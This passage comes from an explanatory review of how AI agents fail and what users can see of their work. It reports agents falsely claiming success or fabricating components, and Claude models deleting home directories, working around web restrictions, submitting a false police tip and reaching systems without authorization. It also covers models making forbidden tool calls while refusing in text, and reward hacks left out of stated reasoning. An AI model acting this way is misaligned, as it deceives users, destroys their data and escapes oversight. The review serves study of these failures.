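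In 34 runs the agents tried to respond to the error, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed it. A typical new plan changed the next action but kept the same false belief. This result may partly reflect the sample, which contained only failed runs. If an agent had fully removed an error, its run might well have succeeded and been left out. The proportion of ignored evidence has the same limitation, because nobody counted how often agents used such evidence in successful runs.

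One instance of the model Claude annotated each run, and the researchers report no human check of its records. For 88 of the runs, they could compare the step where Claude placed the start of the error with a step that people had earlier marked as decisive. The two were at most one step apart in 59% of cases. When they differed, Claude usually chose an earlier step, which makes sense because it was looking for where the error began. The comparison supports the finding that errors begin early, but it doesn't test Claude's judgements about ignored evidence.

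In one case outside the 95 runs, an agent failed without making any dramatic error. It was working in a simulated software company and had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For its remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. When the run ended after 22 minutes, the agent had not copied the code and its account still had the new name.

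Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier point would not have changed the account name back. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agents would have repeated it.

### Reporting success that didn't happen

Some agents report a result they never achieved. Zhao and colleagues found false evidence of success in 26% of failed terminal runs. In 84% of these runs, the false evidence first appeared at or after the point from which the agent never recovered, so it was mostly a response to failure rather than its cause.

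Agents can fabricate missing software components even when nobody has asked them to make anything work. In an experiment from *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), agents set up three software projects, two of which were impossible to configure correctly. One group had to make the tests pass, and the other only had to report whether they passed. Both groups fabricated the missing components in all 24 attempts at the impossible projects. They set up the third project correctly every time.

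Agents can also make false reports without faking evidence. In a test described in *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up an email account. It used up its quota of queries, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the requested songs to a Spotify account but abandoned the removals. Its report listed the additions and didn't mention the unfinished removals.

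An agent can also be wrong about its success because it hasn't checked. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to a shop, and the testers forged a message saying the request had succeeded. The agent declared the task finished at step 5 without looking at the order. When agents that read pages as text declared a task finished, they had failed it 54–85% of the time. The testers had altered these tasks to make them difficult, so the rates would probably be lower on ordinary websites.

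*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training may be the cause. If training rewards reports of completed work and the tasks are easy, the model doesn't need to learn the difference between doing the work and claiming to have done it. The difference matters when a task becomes difficult or tedious, because claiming success is still easier than doing the work.

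### Harm in runs that passed

Rahman and colleagues also searched every run for unsafe actions, including those in which the agent solved the task. They used a keyword search to find candidates, then had a model read the whole run. The main judge found 65 unsafe actions. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. The most common were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13).

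In one run, the agent ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The checker still passed the run because the agent finished its task. Another agent deleted the packages installed on its machine. The two judges found irreversible, destructive actions in only 3 to 14 of the solved runs, or roughly 0.3–1.2%. These runs took place in test environments, unlike the reported cases of agents deleting users' own files.

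The step labels would have missed 54% of the unsafe actions, because a step counted as correct if it helped with the task or at least didn't hinder it. A program's own tests can also pass when an agent's work has left a security fault. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 of these silent failures in 1,030 runs on security tasks.

### Can another model find the mistake?

If a model could locate an agent's first mistake, software could stop the agent or help it go back. Rahman and colleagues gave six leading models the records of flawed runs and asked for the step where each run first went wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software runs, finding the exact step in 26.8% of them, and GPT-5.5 did best on terminal runs, with 32.3%. The models often came close, and GPT-5.5 was within three steps in about half of the runs. On the short science runs, which averaged about ten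 steps, GPT-5.5 found the exact step 63% of the time. People sometimes disagree about which step was the first mistake, so even a perfect judge would not match every label.

Deciding whether a run contained a mistake at all was easier, but the judges made different kinds of errors. On the software runs, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the flawed runs, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had no mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but missed 68% of the flawed runs.

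The researchers then trained a small model, Scout, to label every step. With four billion parameters, it is far smaller than the judges. It first learned from written analyses of 1,904 runs that matched the existing labels, and then practised on the same runs with a reward for accuracy. Most steps are correct, so a lazy model could do well by never finding a mistake. To prevent this, the main part of the reward for flawed runs was

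step score = (share of right steps recognized) × (share of wrong steps recognized)

A model that labels every step as correct identifies 100% of the correct steps and 0% of the incorrect ones. Averaging these two shares would give it a score of 0.5, but multiplying them gives it 0.

Scout located first mistakes better than the larger models, even on science runs, which it had never seen in training. It also raised agents' success rates by choosing the best of several finished attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the success rate was 81.8% for a single attempt, 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose and 90.2% when Scout chose. Scout's lead over Gemini amounts to about five of the 89 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout's choices raised the rate only from 75.6% to 78.0%. As with pass@k, choosing among attempts helps only where someone can discard the others, so it would not work for returns on the shopper's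 real account.

### Eight weeks with a personal assistant

Benchmark runs end within minutes or hours, but an assistant that runs every day can stay broken for weeks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs, such as collecting news and sending daily digests. In every incident, something had failed while the automatic checks showed no problem, and the failure went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days.

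In one case, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and the error messages ended up in a file that was supposed to contain news for the assistant's model. The model used them to write a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models), and the assistant sent it to the user in a routine digest. Wu calls this "fail-plausible", because the user receives a believable false report instead of an error.

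Another failure began when the agent saved a "task complete" note in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. Because of how the surrounding software used that file, any text in it made the model answer messages with a fixed code, which the software removed before sending. The mistake therefore affected every later conversation, and the user got no replies for 13 hours.

A person reading the assistant's output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. The system's 4,286 automatic tests caught almost none, partly because Wu counted only incidents that the tests had missed. Most of the incidents had ordinary causes, such as a job that nobody had scheduled, and only four of the 22 involved fabrication. Wu built and ran the only system studied, and classified the incidents with help from Claude but without independent annotators. The study shows how such failures can happen, but it doesn't measure how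 common they are in other assistants.

### When the user replies

A chatbot's user who knows or suspects that an answer is wrong, such as the sixty-day return deadline, can correct it in the next message. An agent's user also has to know or suspect that something is wrong, but the agent may take dozens of further steps before the user gets a chance to say anything.

A coding agent used through a chat window is both an agent and a conversational system, since it works alone for a while and then reports back to the user. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 such reports from real conversations and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one conversation, a developer's database was missing tables. The agent changed the code and wrote that the tables would now exist, but the developer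 restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent found only after the developer complained that its new code was discarding every command meant to create the tables.

When a developer challenged a claim and the agent admitted the problem, dealing with it took an average of 4.3 more user turns and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's time. The agent often had to finish or repair the work it had claimed to have done, as well as correct its report. These averages exclude false claims that no developer challenged.

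## What harm can an agent do that a conversational system cannot?

An agent can do harm without misleading anyone, because software carries out its commands. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) points out that people can filter or ignore harmful text, but a forbidden tool call may have irreversible consequences as soon as it executes.

### Deletion, submission, payment and disclosure

The table shows how four kinds of action could harm the shopper who wants to return her shoes.

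| Action | What her agent might do | What undoing it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Tidy her inbox and erase the only copy of a receipt | A backup, or another copy from the shop |
| Submission | File a return for the wrong pair | The shop's consent, before the shoes go to someone else |
| Payment | Order a replacement that she didn't ask for | A refund from the seller |
| Disclosure | Put her home address in a public review | Nothing can fully undo it, because people may already have read it |

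Whether an action is reversible often depends on circumstances that the agent can't see. If it deletes a folder, for example, the files may be lost permanently unless there is a copy elsewhere. Deletion is also riskier on the command line, which many agents use, because `rm -rf` removes a folder and its contents without asking for confirmation or moving them to a recycle bin.

An agent can cause harm through an honest error or by overstepping its permission. In an honest error, the agent is trying to do what the user allowed but is wrong about a fact, such as which box belongs to the 42s. An agent oversteps when it does something that the user, or the owner of the system it is working on, has not allowed. This distinction is a poor guide to the damage, since an overstep can be harmless and an honest error can be ruinous. But it matters for prevention, because better information might have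 stopped an honest error, while an agent that oversteps may already have all the information it needs.

### Deleted home directories

In August 2026, two reports described how versions of Claude had mistakenly deleted a user's home directory, the folder that holds their documents, settings and projects.

The first, Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, concerns a developer who asked an agent to back up a Windows computer. Windows normally writes the location of users' folders as `C:\Users\`, but the agent was working in a Unix-style command line, which writes it as `/c/Users/`. Because the agent expected the Windows form, it mistook the home directory for a backup it had put in the wrong place, deleted it, and apologized for a "typo".

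The only source for this account is a pseudonymous Reddit user, who wrote that the agent had wiped the entire drive. The command in the article covers only the user's own folder. If the account is right, the agent was trying to repair a mistake it hadn't made, and doing nothing would have been much safer.

In the second case, the agent was testing a safeguard against this kind of loss. 凤凰网's *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes what happened to a developer called Guillemot, whose coding agents kept leaving junk in the computer's folder for temporary files:

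1. Guillemot asked Claude Fable 5 for a script that would give each agent its own temporary folder and delete it afterwards.
2. Because the script deleted files, Fable 5 started a second instance of the model to review it. Anthropic's safety software classed the work as sensitive and switched it to Claude Opus 5 and then to the older Opus 4.8.
3. Opus 4.8 tested whether the script would recognize the home directory as off limits. The test stored the directory's location in a variable, and the script passed.
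4. Opus 4.8 then cleaned up after its test. The clean-up command used the same variable, which still held the location of the home directory, and deleted what it found there.

Guillemot noticed and stopped the process, but had already lost 700 GB of data and a week's work. The folder of temporary files was untouched. The story seems to rest on Guillemot's own account. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* suggests that the switch to an older model may have contributed. It may have, but reusing a variable is an ordinary programming mistake, and one incident can't show whether Fable 5 would have avoided it.

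Both deletions appear to have been accidental. Neither developer had asked the agent to delete the home directory, and in both accounts the agent was trying to remove something it considered unneeded. The safeguard in the second case worked as intended, but it protected the directory only from the script, not from the clean-up command that the agent ran itself.

A conversational system could have written the same faulty commands, but the developer would have had to copy and run them. They might have spotted their own folder's name in the first command, though the variable in the second would have been harder to catch.

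Agents can also do damage faster than someone watching can stop it. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. At a steady rate, a user who stopped it after ten seconds would already have lost more than 4,600 files.

These cases show how an agent can destroy someone's work, but not how often it happens. Such destruction was rare in the solved test runs that Rahman and colleagues studied.

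### Unintended actions on real websites

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed four kinds of behaviour that the company had observed in Claude:

- It ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It got round a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
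- It used link-shortening services to avoid the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but it was assessing its own models. The assessment is also harder for outsiders to check because the company withheld the organizations' names, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

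Most of these actions were oversteps rather than honest errors. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report, Anthropic calls most of them "persistence", meaning that when Claude couldn't complete a task as given, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Users often want persistence, since an agent that gives up at the first obstacle leaves the task unfinished. But the agent also has to distinguish a technical fault, such as a broken menu, from a deliberate restriction.

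One of the submitted forms went to the Philadelphia police. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on a police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in and submitted the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on October 7. They found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and said that it had never reached them.

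The false tip did little damage because the site had treated it as spam; the agent did nothing to correct it. Submitting the tip was plainly wrong, since the model had no information about the murder. But the incident is hard to classify because the model's task, as Fortune describes it, was to make up things to do on real websites, so the people who designed the task share the responsibility. Claude overstepped more clearly in a separate case, when it submitted a form on a government website instead of stopping before submission.

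*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four earlier ones, which it examines in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In those, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models' instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that believed its instructions made something closer to an honest error about where it was acting, while one that noticed the systems were real and carried on was overstepping.

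Finding such incidents afterwards took a lot of work. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the four. It missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth, which Anthropic found while preparing material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In a separate hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

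### Does a refusal in conversation carry over to action?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and test this mainly by reading the models' replies. This is a good test of a chatbot, but it is a good test of an agent only if a model that refuses in words also refrains from taking the harmful action.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 2,304 prompts covering finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request, harmful or harmless, appeared in three versions: one for ordinary chat, one that gave the model tools, and one that gave it tools and put more pressure on it to comply. The tools included ones for starting a bank transfer, retrieving a patient's record and changing a student's grade. Small programs checked each tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or acting without the required authorization. The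 researchers did not execute the calls.

Their main measure covers only the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat:

gap = refused requests that led to an unsafe call with tools / all refused requests

Qwen3-14B, for example, refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. When given tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289, a gap of about 52%. All five models in the study are open and have 7 to 70 billion parameters.

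| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Gap with tools | Gap with tools and pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 11% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% |

A model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted its behavior in tool calls. Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat, but the gap between chat and tool-call behavior was more than twice as large for Qwen as for Llama. Added pressure affected the gap only for Qwen and Mistral, and most of the gap existed without it.

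A small gap doesn't necessarily mean good judgement. Command R made a tool call on only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It was also reluctant to use tools for harmless requests. Across the five models, 73% to 100% of the harmful requests that led to a tool call produced an unsafe one.

Safety reminders in the developer's standing instructions reduced the gap from 25% to 3% in Gemma and from 37% to 11% in Llama, but Qwen's was still 39%, down from 63%. Instructions that encouraged tool use raised the gap from 25% to 49% in Mistral and from 8% to 18% in Command R, but not in the other three models.

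To look for a cause, Gupta and colleagues measured a signal in each model's internal activity that is associated with refusing. The signal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available, and in all five a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13–34% of the other models'. This worked mostly by stopping the model from making any call, rather than by making the calls safer. The weakening of the signal therefore seems to explain only part of the gap.

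The researchers acknowledge that the tool prompts referred to particular tools and the chat prompts didn't, so the wording changed along with the availability of tools. The study can't separate the effects of these two changes, so its description of the failure as "intrinsic to the tool call setting" is too strong. The researchers also tested single calls rather than long runs, and all the pressure came from the user's message. In real use, an agent can also mistake text in its environment for instructions.

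### Refusing and acting in the same run

Cartagena and Teixeira had already found a more direct contradiction in February 2026, in which a model's final message refused a request although the model had made a forbidden tool call. All six models they tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did this when given simulated tools in six regulated fields. When the models were given safety instructions, it still happened in 219 runs, or about 5% of the runs on harmful requests under that condition.

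Five of the six models made forbidden calls about as often when requests named the tools as when requests only described the goal, so naming a tool probably accounts for few of these models' forbidden calls.

The models differed widely in how often they avoided forbidden calls. Claude avoided them in 74–95% of runs, depending on the standing instructions, and GPT-5.2 in 16–73%. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's written refusals accompanied a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude's. Much of Claude's advantage came from making no tool calls at all, which it did in 74% of runs without special instructions. Among runs with at least one call, all six models were about equally unsafe, avoiding forbidden calls in only 11–24%.

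Some of these contradictions may arise because a model opens a record, sees that it is confidential, and then declines to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira doubt that this explains most cases, because 76% of the 219 runs contained exactly one forbidden call. But a model that checks first and decides afterwards would also make just one forbidden call before refusing. They accept that the order of events doesn't always show what the model was doing, but in either case the agent has already opened the record when it refuses.

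Anthropic found a related problem in pilot tests of Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface. According to The Decoder, the company said some kinds of misuse were "absent or much rarer in text-only interactions". Bhamidipaty and colleagues' robot simulations suggest something similar, although part of that result arose because the models misread their surroundings.

### When text training does carry over

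The abilities to refuse in words and to refuse to act partly overlap. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open models a tool that could only read a given web page. Depending on the model, they used it for 95–100% of harmless requests and 8–90% of harmful ones. Three commercial models used it for 93–99% of harmless requests and 21–44% of harmful ones. All ten models therefore held back to some degree on harmful requests. However, in 34% of the open models' harmful calls, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn.

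The researchers then trained each open model on 80 plain-text refusals of harmful requests and 80 ordinary exchanges. None of these examples contained a tool call. In three models, the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell sharply, while the models still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests.

| Model | Fall in harmful calls |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 percentage points |
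| Hermes-3-8B | 54.8 percentage points |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 61.5 percentage points |

This is good evidence that training on text can affect actions, though the training didn't eliminate the harmful calls. Mistral-Nemo, which started at 90%, still made them for more than a quarter of the harmful requests. The other four models gave no clean result. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls but also used the tool less for harmless requests, two stopped using it for harmless requests, and one produced the same tool-call text over and over.

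Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, with one set of settings, so they treat this as a pilot. Their tool changed nothing outside the model, and it isn't known whether the same training would make an agent more careful about payments or deletions. None of the three studies of refusals includes the strongest models of late 2026.

Looking only at tool calls could mislead testers too. Mistral-7B used the web tool for 8% of the harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven models. But it often answered without the tool, and 67% of its responses to harmful requests were harmful.

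## What can a user see of an agent's work?

A chatbot's work is its reply, so the user can see all of it. An agent's work is a series of actions, which the user usually learns about through records such as a log or a final summary. Each kind of record makes some errors easy to find and others hard.

### What a reply reveals

Someone who asks a chatbot how to return shoes can check every sentence of the reply against the shop's website, but can't see why the chatbot gave that answer. If the reply gives a return period of sixty days when the shop allows thirty, the chatbot may have used another shop's policy or guessed, and the user can't tell which from the reply.

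Many chatbots also display sources or some of their reasoning. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites experiments suggesting that access to sources can help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust in answers they support only weakly.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether explanations help people judge answers they can't check themselves. They gave high-school graduates difficult science and maths problems with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Five groups of 25 people saw different explanations and earned a bonus for each answer they judged correctly. The last column of the table is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

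| What people saw besides the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this better for one-sided arguments than for the full reasoning, which mostly led people to accept more correct answers. Arguments on both sides were the only explanation that clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers, though with groups this small, a six-point difference could be chance. The summaries, which are what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users, made little difference.

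Seeing an AI's reasoning can also lead people to ignore what they know. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had relevant information that they knew the AI lacked. They still agreed with the AI more often when they saw its reasoning (about 81% of the time, compared with 77% when they didn't). Brief reasoning had the same effect as long reasoning.

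### The records of an agent's run

A user may have six kinds of record of an agent's work, though few products offer all of them. The examples in the table come from the return of the size 42 shoes.

| Record | Errors it can reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A misunderstood request, such as a plan to exchange the shoes | Later departures from the plan |
| Stated reasoning | A false belief, such as "the 41s are going back" | Influences that the reasoning leaves out |
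| Live screen | A tick in the wrong box, as it happens | Anything that happens while the user looks away, or outside the screen |
| Log of actions | The step where the run went wrong | The importance of that step among dozens of others |
| Changed files or records | A wrong result, such as an order that lists the 41s for return | How the result came about, and changes elsewhere |
| Final summary | A failure that the agent admits | Errors that the agent missed or left out |

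A person in the same room as a robot can watch it directly, much as a user can watch an agent's live screen, but without knowing what the robot will do next.

The log is the most complete account of the process, but also the most tiring to read. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking web agents' work, gives the example of a shopping agent that keeps refining its search and moving between product pages without making progress. The log lists every click and scroll, although none of them contributed to the answer. The record the agent changed is often quicker to check. The shopper could open her order and read the size without knowing which clicks led there.

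### How much the summary leaves out

Many users read only an agent's summary of its work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' summaries with their plans and logs in 5,851 sessions with real developers. A typical session had 59 actions and a summary with four claims. On average, the summary referred to 9.4% of the actions. When a language model tried to reconstruct the types of action from the summary alone, it scored about 0.2 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

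The 9.4% figure is low partly because the method matched each claim to at most one action. A summary with four claims could cover at most four of 59 actions, even if one claim was that the agent had edited twenty files. A good summary also leaves out most of the log. Whether the claims are true matters more, and some were false. One agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported that it had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload.

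The researchers judged 99 such claims by hand and found that the log supported 36. They drew the sample from claims that simple rules couldn't match to an action, so this isn't a general rate. A language model that judged the same claims accepted 66, so using a second model to check a summary may give false reassurance.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether summaries describe the plan instead of what happened. Their measure is

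drift = share of the summary's actions found in the plan − share found in the log

where the actions must appear in the same order. Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run a test, but skips the test and reports all three. The plan contains all three reported actions and the log contains two, so the drift is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

Agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps on average, and drift was higher in sessions that departed further from the plan. Part of this pattern results from how drift is measured. If the log contains every planned step in order, a summary can't match the plan better than it matches the log, so the drift can't be positive. The result still gives users a reason to compare the summary with the log when an agent has departed from its plan.

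### Does stated reasoning reflect what drives an action?

An agent's reasoning affects what it does next. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), researchers used two versions of a task, one with a certain file locked and one with it unlocked, and gave small Qwen models working on one version the reasoning from the other. The models' next command tended to follow the substituted reasoning, even when that reasoning contradicted the record of the run. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that inserting a single suggested action into the reasoning strongly changed which action the model preferred. But it describes three cases in which a model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway.

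Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separated a possible gap between an agent's reasoning and its stated decision from one between that decision and its action. Agents played poker and labelled their decisions before acting. In three models, the action contradicted the label only 0.7–1.8% of the time. When a program guessed the decision from the free text, the apparent mismatch rose to 22–26% for two of the models, mainly because the text mentioned several options. A user who skims an agent's reasoning could easily misread its decision in the same way.

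However, the decision didn't always follow from the reasoning. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance of winning at 42% and the price of staying in at 16.7% of the pot. It restated the rule it had to follow, which was to raise if the first number exceeded the second by more than five points. It then chose to call, a more cautious move, because of the hand's "marginal strength". Such contradictions made up a third of Haiku's classifiable errors but only 8% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's. A reader would see sensible numbers and the right rule, and would have to apply the rule to notice the error.

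A model's written reasoning can also omit something that influenced the result. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with hints. When a hint had influenced an answer, the models acknowledged it in 69.7% of cases on average, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. A second scoring method gave an average of 82.6%, so the exact rate is uncertain.

Training can make such omissions more common. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which describes a small training run that put pressure on a model's written reasoning. During the run, the share of the model's reward hacks (shortcuts that earn a reward without doing the task properly) that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The run was not part of any production model, but it shows that reasoning can look cleaner while behaviour gets worse.

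An agent's stated reasoning is fairly good evidence of what it is about to do, but weaker evidence of why. If the shoe agent writes that it will send back the 41s, the shopper should stop it. She still has to check the order even when the agent's reasoning looks sensible.

### The failures that users report

Mittal and colleagues studied which failures users notice by collecting 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026. They looked for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way its user hadn't expected or wanted, and excluded cases where the agent simply wasn't able to do the task, such as failing to solve a coding problem. They used the posts to build MANDATE, a list of 23 failure categories in seven groups, and then used GPT-5.1 to label the whole collection with those categories. GPT-5.1 identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts.

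| Group | Share of failures | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Termination and resources | 29.0% | Running without progress (15.4%), excessive cost (9.1%), stopping early (4.5%) |
| Adherence | 26.8% | Ignoring an instruction (13.0%), departing from the agreed course (11.5%), making an unwanted plan (1.8%), not adapting to changes (0.5%) |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | False accounts of its actions (10.3%), its environment (3.2%), its tools (3.1%) or its sources (0.8%) |
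| Autonomy boundaries | 15.7% | Going beyond the task (7.5%), not asking before a serious action (4.2%), bypassing security (1.3%), asking needlessly (1.2%), leaving its role (0.8%), giving other agents too much work or power (0.6%) |
| Social norms | 6.8% | Overconfidence (3.6%), giving in to a mistaken user (1.4%), flattery or excessive apology (1.3%), overrating its own work (0.5%) |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | Revealing data to people or tools that shouldn't have it |
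| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | Passing a check without doing what the user wanted |

These shares don't measure how often agents fail. People choose what to post, and they probably post more about frustrating or unusual failures than routine ones. The posts were also skewed towards coding, because communities about coding were among the largest and most active. The classifier was usually right when it flagged a failure (precision 0.95), but it missed about a third of the failures that human annotators found. The largest limitation in using these posts to study what users can see is that people only post about failures they have noticed.

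The researchers therefore surveyed 73 experienced users, most of whom worked in software engineering or research. When asked to recall a failure, only 36 described a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read short scenarios illustrating five categories and said whether they had experienced anything similar. With these reminders, every category was familiar to at least one participant. Flattery or excessive apology was familiar to 13 of the 16 people who rated it, although nobody had recalled it unprompted. How often a failure appeared on Reddit was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it.

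Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. The categories they rated more serious tended to be harder to notice in their view (a rank correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing, where −1 would be a perfect inverse order). They rated bypassing security, acting without asking and giving false accounts of actions as both serious and hard to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who only thought it plausible.

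These ratings have limits too. Each category had only 14 to 17 raters, and almost half of the 365 ratings came from people who hadn't experienced the failure and had to imagine it. People can report only the failures they noticed. Just one of 14 participants reported experiencing an exposure of information, which could mean that such exposures are rare or that they usually go unnoticed.

### Checking work that looks fine

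In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what people notice by having 36 participants complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. In the other two, it had a defect that made the tests fail, and a comment explained the problem. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent.

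The researchers recorded the results, every message and test, typing and cursor movements, where participants looked, and signals such as heart activity and breathing. After each task, participants rated their confidence and how thoroughly they had checked.

Participants readily found the visible defects, which isn't surprising, since the tests had to pass before they could move on. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). In 79% of the tasks where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

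Most participants checked the code, but many checked the wrong thing. In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Neither rerunning the supplied example nor testing a cancelled charge would reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the total should be zero. The table gives the number of silent-defect tasks in which participants reached each stage.

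| Stage | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these stages. In five tasks, they had evidence of the defect in front of them but didn't understand what it meant.

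Participants typed and moved the cursor about as much with silent defects as with correct code, once the researchers allowed for the time each task took. Without a visible failure, they had little reason to change how they worked. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9%) when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence that the effect fades.

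More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The overall fix rate rose from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results. They checked no more often in the second round but recognized more of the defects.

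The body sensors were of little use. Heart activity and breathing didn't differ between kinds of task or between defects that people found and missed, and eye movements gave no reliable sign either. Participants who fixed a silent defect spent more of their time not typing (62%, compared with 43% for those who didn't fix it), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. They also took nearly twice as long, but some of that time would have gone on the repair.

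The tasks were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the 39% figure doesn't predict how many defects a developer would catch at work. The study does show that people can be active and confident while missing the error, which matters because most failed runs end without any sign of trouble.

### Do more visible steps mean better oversight?

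*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of displaying a computer-use agent's steps in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, normally shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

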